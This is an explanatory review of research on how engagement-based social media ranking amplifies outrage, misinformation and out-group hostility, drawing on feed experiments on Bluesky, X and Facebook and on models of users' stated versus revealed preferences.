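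Juul and Ugander's work does not explain why false stories are more infectious. Novelty remains a plausible reason. A much-publicised 2017 study that blamed short attention spans is not reliable evidence, since BuzzFeed News' *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted* reports that two errors invalidated its conclusion. Emotion is another possible reason. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media* examined the wording of rumours rather than the replies to them, and found that false rumours more often used negative language and words associated with disgust, fear and surprise.

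### Moral and emotional words

Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, usually with a wish to blame or punish someone. Early studies examined it by counting words. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted "moral-emotional" words, which appear on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. They called this pattern moral contagion.

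Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, objected that this kind of correlation proves very little. To show this, they invented "XYZ contagion", the absurd idea that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. Those letters predicted more sharing in four of their six collections of tweets (quoted in Bownds, 2022). In their tests, the moral contagion model did no better than the XYZ model.

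The letter Z is not a plausible reason for sharing a tweet, but longer tweets may contain more of every letter and also get shared more. If so, they would contain more moral words too. With hundreds of thousands of tweets, even a meaningless pattern can pass the usual statistical tests.

Brady and Van Bavel, two of the original researchers, repeated the analysis with new colleagues on 849,266 messages, using a method fixed in advance (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*). The topics included Brett Kavanaugh's Supreme Court nomination, the death of George Floyd and mask-wearing during the pandemic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook, Twitter*. The team also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories, covering about 4.8 million messages.

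| Study | Extra sharing per moral-emotional word |
|---|---|
| Original, 2017 | 20% |
| Replication, 2025 | 15% |
| Pooled estimate, 27 studies | 12% (95% confidence interval 6–19%) |

The pooled estimate is a little over half of the original but clearly above zero. The researchers found a similar pattern when they used GPT-3.5, a language model, to judge whether whole messages were moral and emotional. This helps with a weakness of word lists, which can't recognise sarcasm or context.

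The new work suggests that the original result was not a fluke. It doesn't fully answer Burton and colleagues' criticism, because a correlation that appears in 27 studies may still have another cause. A useful test would be to measure XYZ contagion in the same 27 collections and see whether it also averages 12 per cent. Moral-emotional words are also a loose measure of outrage, since the word lists include praise as well as blame.

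Even a 12 per cent advantage, if it stayed constant, would increase the angry posts in the earlier example from 50 to 76 per cent of the feed in ten rounds.

*The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* (Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel, 2020) attributes the spread of moralised posts to motivation, attention and design. People share these posts partly to show which group they belong to. The posts are also hard to ignore, and features such as likes and ranking reward both tendencies. If this explanation is right, posts about a rival group should do especially well.

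### Naming the other side

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, tested this idea on 2.73 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted each post's references to Democrats and Republicans, including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist". They then estimated how each additional reference was associated with sharing, controlling for factors such as the account's number of followers.

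| Each additional word | Change in sharing |
|---|---|
| About the opposing party (the out-group) | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| About one's own party | +5% (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The out-group effect was larger for politicians (99 per cent) than for news outlets (41 per cent), and it appeared on both platforms and for both parties. It remained when the researchers used only general labels such as "right-wing", so it wasn't only about Donald Trump.

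A post can mention opponents without attacking them, however. One of the most popular posts in the study, shared 82,886 times on Facebook, was a liberal outlet's true and insult-free announcement that President Trump had been impeached. Facebook's emoji reactions are better evidence of hostility, since each out-group word went with about 2.2 times as many angry reactions. Words about the writer's own party went with an increase in "love" reactions that was less than half as large.

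Rathje and colleagues also stress that their data are correlational and come mostly from the years before the 2020 election, when American politics was unusually hostile. They knew how often people shared a post but not how many people saw it. If Facebook or Twitter showed posts about political opponents to more people, ranking would account for some of the extra sharing. Separating the effect of ranking from people's own tendency to share these posts requires experiments that change the ranking.

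### Outrage and misinformation

McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) combined the two lines of research in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*. They analysed more than a million Facebook links and 44,529 tweets, and ran two experiments with 1,475 participants. Links from misinformation sources provoked more outrage than links from trustworthy ones, and outrage helped misinformation spread at least as much as it helped trustworthy news.

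People were also more willing to share misinformation without reading it first when it provoked outrage. The researchers suggest that sharing an outraged post can serve a person's purpose even if the post is inaccurate. Someone who shares a story to condemn a politician, or to show friends which side they're on, succeeds as soon as those friends see it. Ugander's favoured remedy, reminding people to think about accuracy, may therefore work poorly when posts make them angriest.

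Trustworthy outlets also publish stories that make people angry, and the anger helped those stories spread too, so these findings don't make outrage a reliable sign of falsehood. A ranking system that rewards angry responses would promote stories from both trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets, but it would give a larger boost to the sources that provoke more anger.

### How people learn to post outrage

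Writers also respond to likes and shares. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) trained software to recognise outrage in tweets and used it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Those whose outraged tweets received more likes and retweets than usual tended to express more outrage afterwards.

The daily effect was small. A user who normally got five likes or retweets per tweet, but got ten for an outraged one, would be expected to express about 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day. This effect could add up if the rewards continued, though the researchers did not show that it grows without limit.

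Two experiments with 240 people provide better evidence of cause and effect. Participants chose between outraged and neutral posts on a simulated Twitter, where the researchers controlled how many likes each post received. They learned to pick outrage when it brought more likes, and they also copied what seemed normal in their network. Among Twitter users with ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, likes and shares had less effect on how much outrage people expressed. These users may be following the norm around them, without needing a reward for each angry post.

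A platform can therefore change what people write as well as what they see. The European parties that told Facebook they had become more negative after its 2018 change were describing a deliberate form of this learning. An ordinary user might simply notice that a joke about a rival party got far more likes than a photo of the garden.

### Why the truth is at a disadvantage

A writer who makes things up can give a more surprising or infuriating version of an event than an accurate writer, who is limited to what happened.

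Suppose the appeal of any version of an event is a random number between 0 and 1. The true version has an average appeal of 0.5. If a fabricator invents *n* versions and publishes the most appealing one, its average appeal is *n*/(*n* + 1), so nine attempts give an average of 0.9. The fabricator doesn't need to know much about human nature, because they can try several stories and keep the one that works. Believability limits this advantage, since some people won't share a story they think is absurd.

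Accuracy also takes time. If an event's novelty faded along the Digg curve from the moment the first account appeared, a reporter who spent the next two hours checking would publish after about 63 per cent of that novelty had gone. The report might also be dull, because checking a sensational claim often shows that nothing happened.

Accurate writers can still compete by choosing which events to write about. A news outlet that picks the most enraging story from a thousand true ones may attract as much attention as someone who invents one. Even if every claim in its reports were correct, its readers would come away with a badly distorted idea of how often such things happen. Fact-checking wouldn't catch this because there would be no false statement to correct.

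### When accurate or positive posts spread

False stories tend to spread further than true ones, but there are many exceptions, some of them in the studies that established the tendency. Vosoughi and colleagues measured individual cascades, each made up of a tweet and its retweets, but one story can have many cascades if people post it independently. In their data, true rumours were more likely than false ones to have over 1,000 cascades. A true story could therefore reach more people in total even if each tweet about it spread less. In an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, true rumours received more shares on average than false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues considered that study less conclusive because it was smaller and ended before false news became more common after 2013.

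Whether negative posts spread further also depends on their subject. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* found that negative posts about politics spread more than positive ones after both welcome and unwelcome events. But in *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*, each additional positive word in a tweet about the research was associated with 7.5 per cent more retweets, while negative words made no clear difference. Rathje and colleagues found one exception within political news, where negative words were associated with about 2 per cent fewer shares for conservative outlets on Facebook.

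People also share things because they find them useful or inspiring. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2012) examined which *New York Times* articles readers emailed most often. Readers were more likely to email articles that evoked anger, but also those that evoked awe or were practically useful, and they emailed positive articles more than negative ones overall. People may consider what a friend would enjoy or need when choosing an article to send them, but think more about how sharing it will look to others when posting on a public feed.

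Outrage can also be useful. Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel (2019) note that people have used social networks to organise revolutions and raise awareness of social problems, and that this depends on spreading moralised content. If a landlord leaves a building without heating in January, a tenant's angry post may be accurate and may get the boiler repaired. A calmer post might reach nobody who can help. A system that counts replies would score the tenant's post the same as an invented story about a landlord that drew as many replies.

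## Does engagement ranking amplify outrage, and does it change people?

The effects of ranking on what people see, what they believe and what they do need separate evidence. A feed can show people more angry posts without making them angrier, or change their opinions without changing what they post. Experiments that randomly assign people to different feeds can provide this evidence.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

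Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, measured all three on Bluesky, a social network that resembles X but lets outsiders build their own feeds. The researchers could therefore write the ranking themselves. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky, and randomly gave each person one of three feeds for eight weeks around the presidential election of November 2024:

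- **Engagement feed:** the software took the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week, then chose those most like the posts the participant had engaged with before.
- **Chronological feed:** the newest posts came first.
- **"Diversified extremity" feed:** the software also looked for engaging posts, but ranked political posts lower if they were toxic or came from people who post constantly.

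The researchers collected about 20 million posts and surveyed the participants weekly. They drew the chronological feed from Bluesky's general stream of posts, so it showed roughly what the whole network was writing. Studies of X usually use a feed of posts from accounts the person follows as the baseline instead.

Participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. Of the 2,000 recruits, 1,834 opened their assigned feed and 1,475 completed the study. In each group, between 17 and 22 per cent of those who opened their feed dropped out, and chance could explain the differences.

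### What the engagement feed showed people

The engagement feed contained much more outrage than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content rose by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. The higher figure seems to apply only to outrage. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university's business school, reports 57.3 per cent more political posts after the election, and a third-party summary of the paper gives 79.2 per cent for outrage.

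Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts contained political language. If the chronological feed had the same proportion, a 57.3 per cent increase would raise it to almost 40 per cent.

Toxic posts increased less. The researchers used Google's definition of a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one likely to make someone leave a discussion. About 6 per cent of Bluesky posts met it. According to the third-party summary, the increase was 13 to 17 per cent, which would mean about seven toxic posts in every 100 instead of six.

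The engagement feed amplified outrage about twice as strongly after election day, although the researchers did not change the feed that day. The size of the effect therefore depends on what people are writing and responding to at the time. Bluesky was also growing very quickly. In a sample of 2,862 frequent posters, those who had joined since September expressed slightly more outrage than earlier members, though they were no more toxic. New members could appear in every feed, so their arrival alone doesn't explain the gap between feeds, but it may have helped widen it.

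Much of the toxicity came from strangers. In all three feeds, posts from outside people's networks were more often toxic than posts from inside them. The toxic share peaked at 15.8 per cent for outside posts and 10 per cent for inside posts.

*Nature* had experts review the plan before the experiment began. In the published reviews, one reviewer thought that counting the outrage in each feed was almost a check that the software worked as designed. That is a fair objection to the results for the diversified feed, which the researchers built to contain less toxicity. But they did not design the engagement feed to select outrage. It contained more outrage because it selected posts based on what Bluesky's users had already responded to. Milli and colleagues had likewise found that Twitter's ranking amplified anger and hostility towards the other party.

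### What people believed about each other

People with the engagement feed perceived more dislike between Democrats and Republicans than people with the chronological feed did, particularly after the election. On scales of 0 to 100, the post-election differences were about 3.5 points for their own party's dislike of the other party and 4.5 points for the other party's dislike of theirs, according to the third-party summary.

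Their own opinions didn't become more extreme. The researchers asked about six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control, and measured how far people's answers lay from the middle of the scale. The engagement group's answers were 0.46 points more extreme before the election and 0.37 points more extreme after it, on a 100-point scale. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the margin of error rules out a difference much above 1.8 points.

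The engagement group rated toxic political posts about 4 to 5 points less acceptable than the chronological group did, on a scale from −50 to 50, both in their own judgement and in their guesses about other people's. They underestimated how much toxicity others would tolerate. The researchers had expected people who saw more toxic posts to think that other users found such posts acceptable. Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with angry objections, which lead readers to conclude that the community disapproves. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

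Before the election, the engagement group's estimate of the share of Bluesky's content that was toxic was 3.75 percentage points lower than the chronological group's, even though its feed contained more toxic content. Both groups guessed far too high, with the chronological group overestimating the share by about 33 percentage points. Errors that large probably reflect people's general ideas about social media more than what one feed showed them for a few weeks.

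### What people did

Northwestern University reports that the engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. It also didn't lead them to log in more often, which is surprising for a feed designed to attract engagement. The study may have hidden a difference because it required everyone to log in and interact regularly.

Among the posts people engaged with, the proportion about social or political groups was half a percentage point higher with the engagement feed than with the chronological one. But the toxic proportion was 1.6 points lower and the negative proportion was 4.4 points lower. Seeing more hostility apparently didn't make most people more inclined to engage with it.

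According to the third-party summary, only 13.6 per cent of participants ever responded to toxic posts, and the most active 5 per cent accounted for three-quarters of those responses. Kellogg Insight quotes Brady calling this a "massive asymmetry" and attributes the spread of extreme content to ranking systems that amplify the engagement of small groups.

A small, combative minority can therefore shape the feed of people who never respond to provocations. In an invented example, 100 people see two posts, a picture of a garden and a provocation. Three people like the picture. Four of the five most combative people reply to the provocation, and everyone else ignores it. A system that ranks posts by total responses puts the provocation first for all 100. A system that predicts each person's responses separately would do better if it had enough data on each person. The engagement feed matched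 posts to people's past behaviour, but it chose from posts already popular across Bluesky.

The experiment found no change in behaviour, but this is limited evidence against an effect. One reviewer of an earlier plan, which had 1,600 recruits, pointed out that feeds usually have tiny effects on attitudes. The reviewer cited a Facebook study that needed 17,635 people to detect effects of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people normally differ). The final experiment was somewhat larger than the earlier plan, but it could still have missed small changes.

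### The calmer feed

The diversified feed lowered the scores of posts about politics and social issues if they were toxic or if the author had posted more than five times in 24 hours, which only about the top 1 per cent of users do. It raised their scores if they were constructive, meaning they made specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect. It ranked posts on other subjects by predicted engagement.

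People who received this feed saw less outrage and toxicity than those with the engagement feed. They logged in about as often, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. They also had a more accurate idea of how acceptable others found toxic posts, which the engagement group underestimated. According to the third-party summary, the feed did not significantly reduce the hostility people perceived between the parties.

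The feed's scoring formula, given in the paper's supplementary material, includes a penalty for toxicity. Kellogg Insight, quoting Brady, instead describes the feed as only downranking the most prolific accounts, regardless of content. Because the formula penalised toxicity directly, it caused some of the fall in toxic posts by design, and the experiment can't show how large the fall would have been if the researchers had penalised only prolific accounts.

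However, the feed showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, even though its formula rewarded them. The researchers found two likely reasons. First, about a tenth of the constructive posts also expressed outrage, typically by adding a sentence of indignation to a careful argument, and the engagement feed promoted these along with other outraged posts. Second, the most prolific accounts wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts than other people, so the penalty removed some of both. For example, someone posting updates from a long council meeting could pass five posts and incur the penalty.

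### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the ranking system that X was actually using, rather than one of their own as the Bluesky researchers did. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports their experiment, the one with nearly 5,000 users mentioned earlier. X let people choose between its ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's help.

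The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov in July 2023. About 76 per cent were already using the ranked feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. They randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The researchers could then measure the effect of turning ranking on and the effect of turning it off, each time comparing people who switched feeds with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

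| Outcome | Effect of switching ranking on | Effect of switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
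| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The figures in this table are percentage points. All the effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. On this index, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

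That is a modest shift, and the estimates come from only about 1,200 people. Several individual results are barely significant. The combined index is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on picking the questions that happened to show an effect. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true shift could be quite small.

Switching ranking on did not affect which party people supported or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than the other one. The estimate for the two combined was close to zero in both directions. People did become more conservative on certain questions, but this shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

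### What X promoted

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. It captured more than 268,000 posts from each.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| With conservative political content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
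| With liberal political content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The biggest change was that posts from news organisations fell by more than half. Entertainment filled most of the gap, and political activists took most of the rest. The researchers did not check whether the posts were true, but news organisations usually have editors and publish corrections, and activists often don't, so the change gives some reason to worry about accuracy. X's users may prefer to get their news elsewhere.

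Posts in the ranked feed had on average nearly five times as many likes and about five times as many comments as those in the chronological feed, as one would expect from a system that promotes engagement. This difference does not explain why conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. They may have drawn more engagement from the kinds of users X was giving weight to, or X may have favoured them in some other way. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it measured the effect of the whole system. It also didn't measure outrage, so its results about opinions are not evidence that outrage changed them.

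### Why switching off may change nothing

An earlier and larger experiment had suggested that feeds have no political effects. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these people used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change.

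This matches the results on X for people who switched ranking off. If switching ranking off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the index of political opinions would have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations. The estimate was instead a rise of 0.017, and its significance level implies a margin of error of roughly 0.04 in either direction, which is precise enough to rule out a full reversal.

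Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow can explain the difference. People who switched ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and the accounts people follow still appear in their chronological feed after they switch ranking off. To check this, the researchers examined the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the experiment. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one had 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment.

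Following a few busy accounts can greatly change a chronological feed. Suppose someone follows 100 people who each post once a day. The ranked feed then shows her posts from five activists who each post 20 times a day, and she follows them. When she goes back to the chronological feed, half of the posts come from those five activists. She sees them because the ranked feed led her to follow the activists, even though no ranking system is selecting their posts any more.

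If this explanation is right, studies that switch ranking off underestimate its influence. Most Facebook users in 2020 had already used ranked feeds for years, and any effects on their opinions and lists of friends could have lasted through a few months without ranking. The explanation also fits a 2018 experiment in which researchers paid people to leave Facebook altogether and the participants became less politically polarised. People who leave stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow as well as from the ones Facebook recommends.

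There are other possible explanations. People who had chosen X's chronological feed before the experiment were older, better educated and more interested in news than those on the ranked feed. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the contrast between switching ranking on and switching it off, but the groups may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. People who change a default setting may also react differently to political posts from strangers. Facebook in 2020 may also have had less political influence than X in 2023. A direct test would be to switch ranking on for Facebook users who have never had it, but there are probably few of them left.

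### Moving only the hostile posts

Replacing one whole feed with another changes many things at once. On X, ranking put more activists but also more entertainment in people's feeds, which could have opposite effects on how people feel about their political opponents. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, later published in *Science*). They changed the position of certain political posts and left most of X's ranking alone.

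Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and moved those posts up or down in the feed as people browsed. The researchers were testing whether feeds polarise people specifically by showing them polarising content. They argued that a chronological feed is too blunt a test, because it changes the amount of such content only indirectly.

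Changing people's exposure to hostile posts affected their feelings towards the opposing party. Even small changes had a measurable effect within days, according to a summary by Walter Beckwith for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This is the most direct evidence that such posts can change how people feel, since the rest of the feed stayed much the same.

Piccardi and colleagues showed that the position of hostile posts can influence feelings. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that X's ranked feed had no effect on affective polarisation, because the effect of X's own ranking depends on how much hostility it adds. The ranking might not have increased the most hostile posts enough to matter, or its extra entertainment might have offset their effect. The experiments also took place at different times, and the effect of a few days' exposure might fade if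 people get used to it.

### How much of this is harm?

The experiments give good evidence that ranking by engagement can increase the outrage people see. Similar results on Bluesky and Twitter make it unlikely that the effect is limited to one platform. The evidence that engagement ranking changes opinions is weaker, and the kind of change seems to depend on what a platform promotes. X made some people more conservative on certain issues, while Bluesky's engagement feed made people think the parties were more hostile to each other. Neither experiment found that ranking made people dislike the other party more or hold more extreme views.

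A large percentage increase can also exaggerate how much of a problem ranking creates. If the engagement feed on Bluesky had seven toxic posts in every 100 and the chronological feed had six, ranking accounts for only about one in seven of the toxic posts people saw. Ranking accounts for a much larger share of outraged posts, since an increase of 79 per cent means that it added about 44 of every 100 in the engagement feed.

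Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that public debate often overstates these harms. They reject the common beliefs that the average person sees a great deal of problematic content, that algorithms are mostly to blame, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. They were writing about misinformation, before the Bluesky results were published, but the figures for toxic posts fit their argument quite well, though those for outrage fit it less well. An average can also hide a minority who see far more than everyone else, which probably includes the few people who keep responding to toxic posts.

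The estimates for X also describe its 2023 ranking algorithm, which the company has since rewritten. Gauthier and colleagues warn that the effects may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. A different owner, or the same one using different ranking weights, could push opinions in another direction or have no political effect. Bluesky's users lean to the left, and the experiment there took place during an unusually tense election, so its results may not apply to other platforms or calmer periods.

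Seven or eight weeks is also short compared with the years most people have spent using ranked feeds. The effect on opinions might grow with longer exposure, or it might level off once people have followed the accounts they find persuasive. Extrapolating a seven-week effect linearly over ten years would give an absurdly large number. The effect's persistence after the ranked feed is switched off doesn't show whether it would grow with longer exposure.

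These experiments also don't measure how ranking influences what people write, which affects readers of chronological feeds too. Each experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people at most, while politicians, journalists and other users kept writing for the feeds everyone else had. To measure this influence, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities and compare what their members write.

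## Do people want what holds their attention?

Social media companies argue that people keep using their apps because they find them valuable. Mark Zuckerberg made this argument to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, at a trial over whether Meta and Google had designed Instagram and YouTube to addict children. He said he believed that "if something is valuable, people will use it more because it's useful to them" (Fortune, 2026). When Meta's own lawyer questioned him, he asked why people would stay if they felt they weren't having a good experience (WSKG, *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, 2026).

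Economists call what a person's behaviour suggests they want a revealed preference, and what the person says they want a stated preference. They have often trusted behaviour more, because people's answers may not predict what they do, and some people say what they think researchers hope to hear. Behaviour can also show what people give up to get something, such as the evenings someone spends watching cookery videos.

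*Takeaways* (Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told the jury Meta used to set goals for time spent on Instagram but now focused on "utility and value". In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he dated the change to 2017, according to WSOC-TV's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms*. But the plaintiff's lawyer in Los Angeles, Mark Lanier, produced a document in which Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described a personal goal of getting on track to pass TikTok in time spent. Mosseri must have written it well after 2017, because he also wrote that Reels, a video feature launched in 2020, had driven time to record levels. Another document, from 2022, projected that average time on Instagram would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg replied that these figures were what Meta expected if it did good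 work, not goals.

The time people spend on an app probably doesn't always rise with the value they get from it, so which of the two a company aims for can matter. Lanier raised the case of 11-year-olds. He showed the jury a 2020 Meta document reporting that they were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Meta's apps. By Zuckerberg's reasoning, the apps are unusually valuable to 11-year-olds, even though Meta's rules ban children of that age from using them.

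### How more time can mean less benefit

A guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a mathematical model of social media. They assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, and show that it can still mistake what holds users' attention for what they want.

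In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. The reflective self can decide to leave only when a post doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive self is likely to do.

Four quantities determine how a visit goes:

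- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that a post appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) posts and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the user remains only for as long as posts keep appealing to the impulsive self, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average. These posts are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each one costs *W* in lost time. For anyone who opens the app, the expected totals are therefore

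posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

For example, suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, and the company makes its posts steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts viewed | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (a visit would cost her 4, so she stays away) |

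The company can see how many posts she views but not how much she benefits. As *p* rises from 0 to 0.8, her visits become 40 per cent longer and her benefit falls by 80 per cent. If *p* rises a little further, she quits. A company that took longer visits as a sign of happiness would not expect this. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

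The company could also have lengthened her visits by making the posts interesting for longer. With *p* at 0 and *q* at about 0.93, she would again view 14 posts on average, but her benefit would be 7. The company can't tell from the length of her visits alone which change it has made.

A moreish post can be worth reading, so suppose that raising *p* also raises *v*, by 0.4 times as much. The user's benefit now rises at first, from 5 to a peak of 6 when she views 11 posts. If the company maximises the length of her visits, she views between 18 and 19 posts and gains nothing. The host at the party can therefore still serve crisps, but needs to know that they are different from salad. A feed makes this harder because it can choose from an enormous stock of posts. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a host who can engineer each crisp to make guests eat as many as possible.

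The model partly supports Zuckerberg. A user who keeps coming back must expect to benefit overall, or her reflective self would not open the app. But she could be better off with shorter visits. The model also assumes that people can accurately predict how much they will benefit, which seems optimistic, given that someone can open an app to check one message and stay for 40 minutes. In experiments that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, people induced to stop using social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier.

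The numbers above are invented, and the theory can't show where any real feed falls in the table. To find that out, researchers have to ask people what they want and compare their answers with their behaviour.

### The scandal and the savings tips

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to read them. They used the answers to train models that predicted both preferences, and built two recommendation systems that differed only in which preference they favoured when the two conflicted.

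In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts of news articles. The software then recommended each person one of ten other articles, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. The main results cover the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal predictions led to different articles, and compare those given a recommendation based on actual preference with those given one based on ideal preference.

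| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted to read it. The system aimed at ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips than a story about a paternity scandal. The other system did the opposite, and its readers had more fun.

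This is good evidence that the two kinds of preference differ and that software can learn to predict both, but weaker evidence that people were better off. Participants gave their ratings soon after reading a single article, and nobody checked whether those who read about saving money saved any. Some may also have felt they ought to value an article about personal finance. A company judging the two systems by clicks would have chosen the one aimed at actual preferences, even though people said they were slightly more likely to use the other again.

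### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking system in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each person, while covering the screen to hide them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed participants both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

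Among political tweets, 62 per cent of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, according to an earlier version of the paper. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent, compared with 38 per cent. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. The ranked feed made them somewhat happier and much angrier. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that people return to things that make them feel good.

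Overall, users said they wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's (by 0.18 standard deviations). Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. The companies' defence is therefore not clearly wrong for most subjects, but it fails for politics.

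Milli and colleagues next ranked the same tweets by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. The tweets in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed. But the feed was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because the new feed left out attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

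This is why the researchers warned that ranking by stated preference might strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly see opinions they already hold. Twitter's engagement ranking did something closer to the opposite, raising the share of political tweets from the other side from 11 per cent in the chronological feed to 16 per cent, while the share from the reader's own side barely changed (48 to 50 per cent). A feed can evidently show people more tweets from their opponents and still make them think worse of those opponents.

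The warning is tentative, because the stated-preference feed had only about 20 tweets to choose from, and engagement ranking had already selected about half of them. People might welcome polite tweets from the other side if a feed showed them some. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without showing readers more from their own side. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study measured their reactions at only one point in time.

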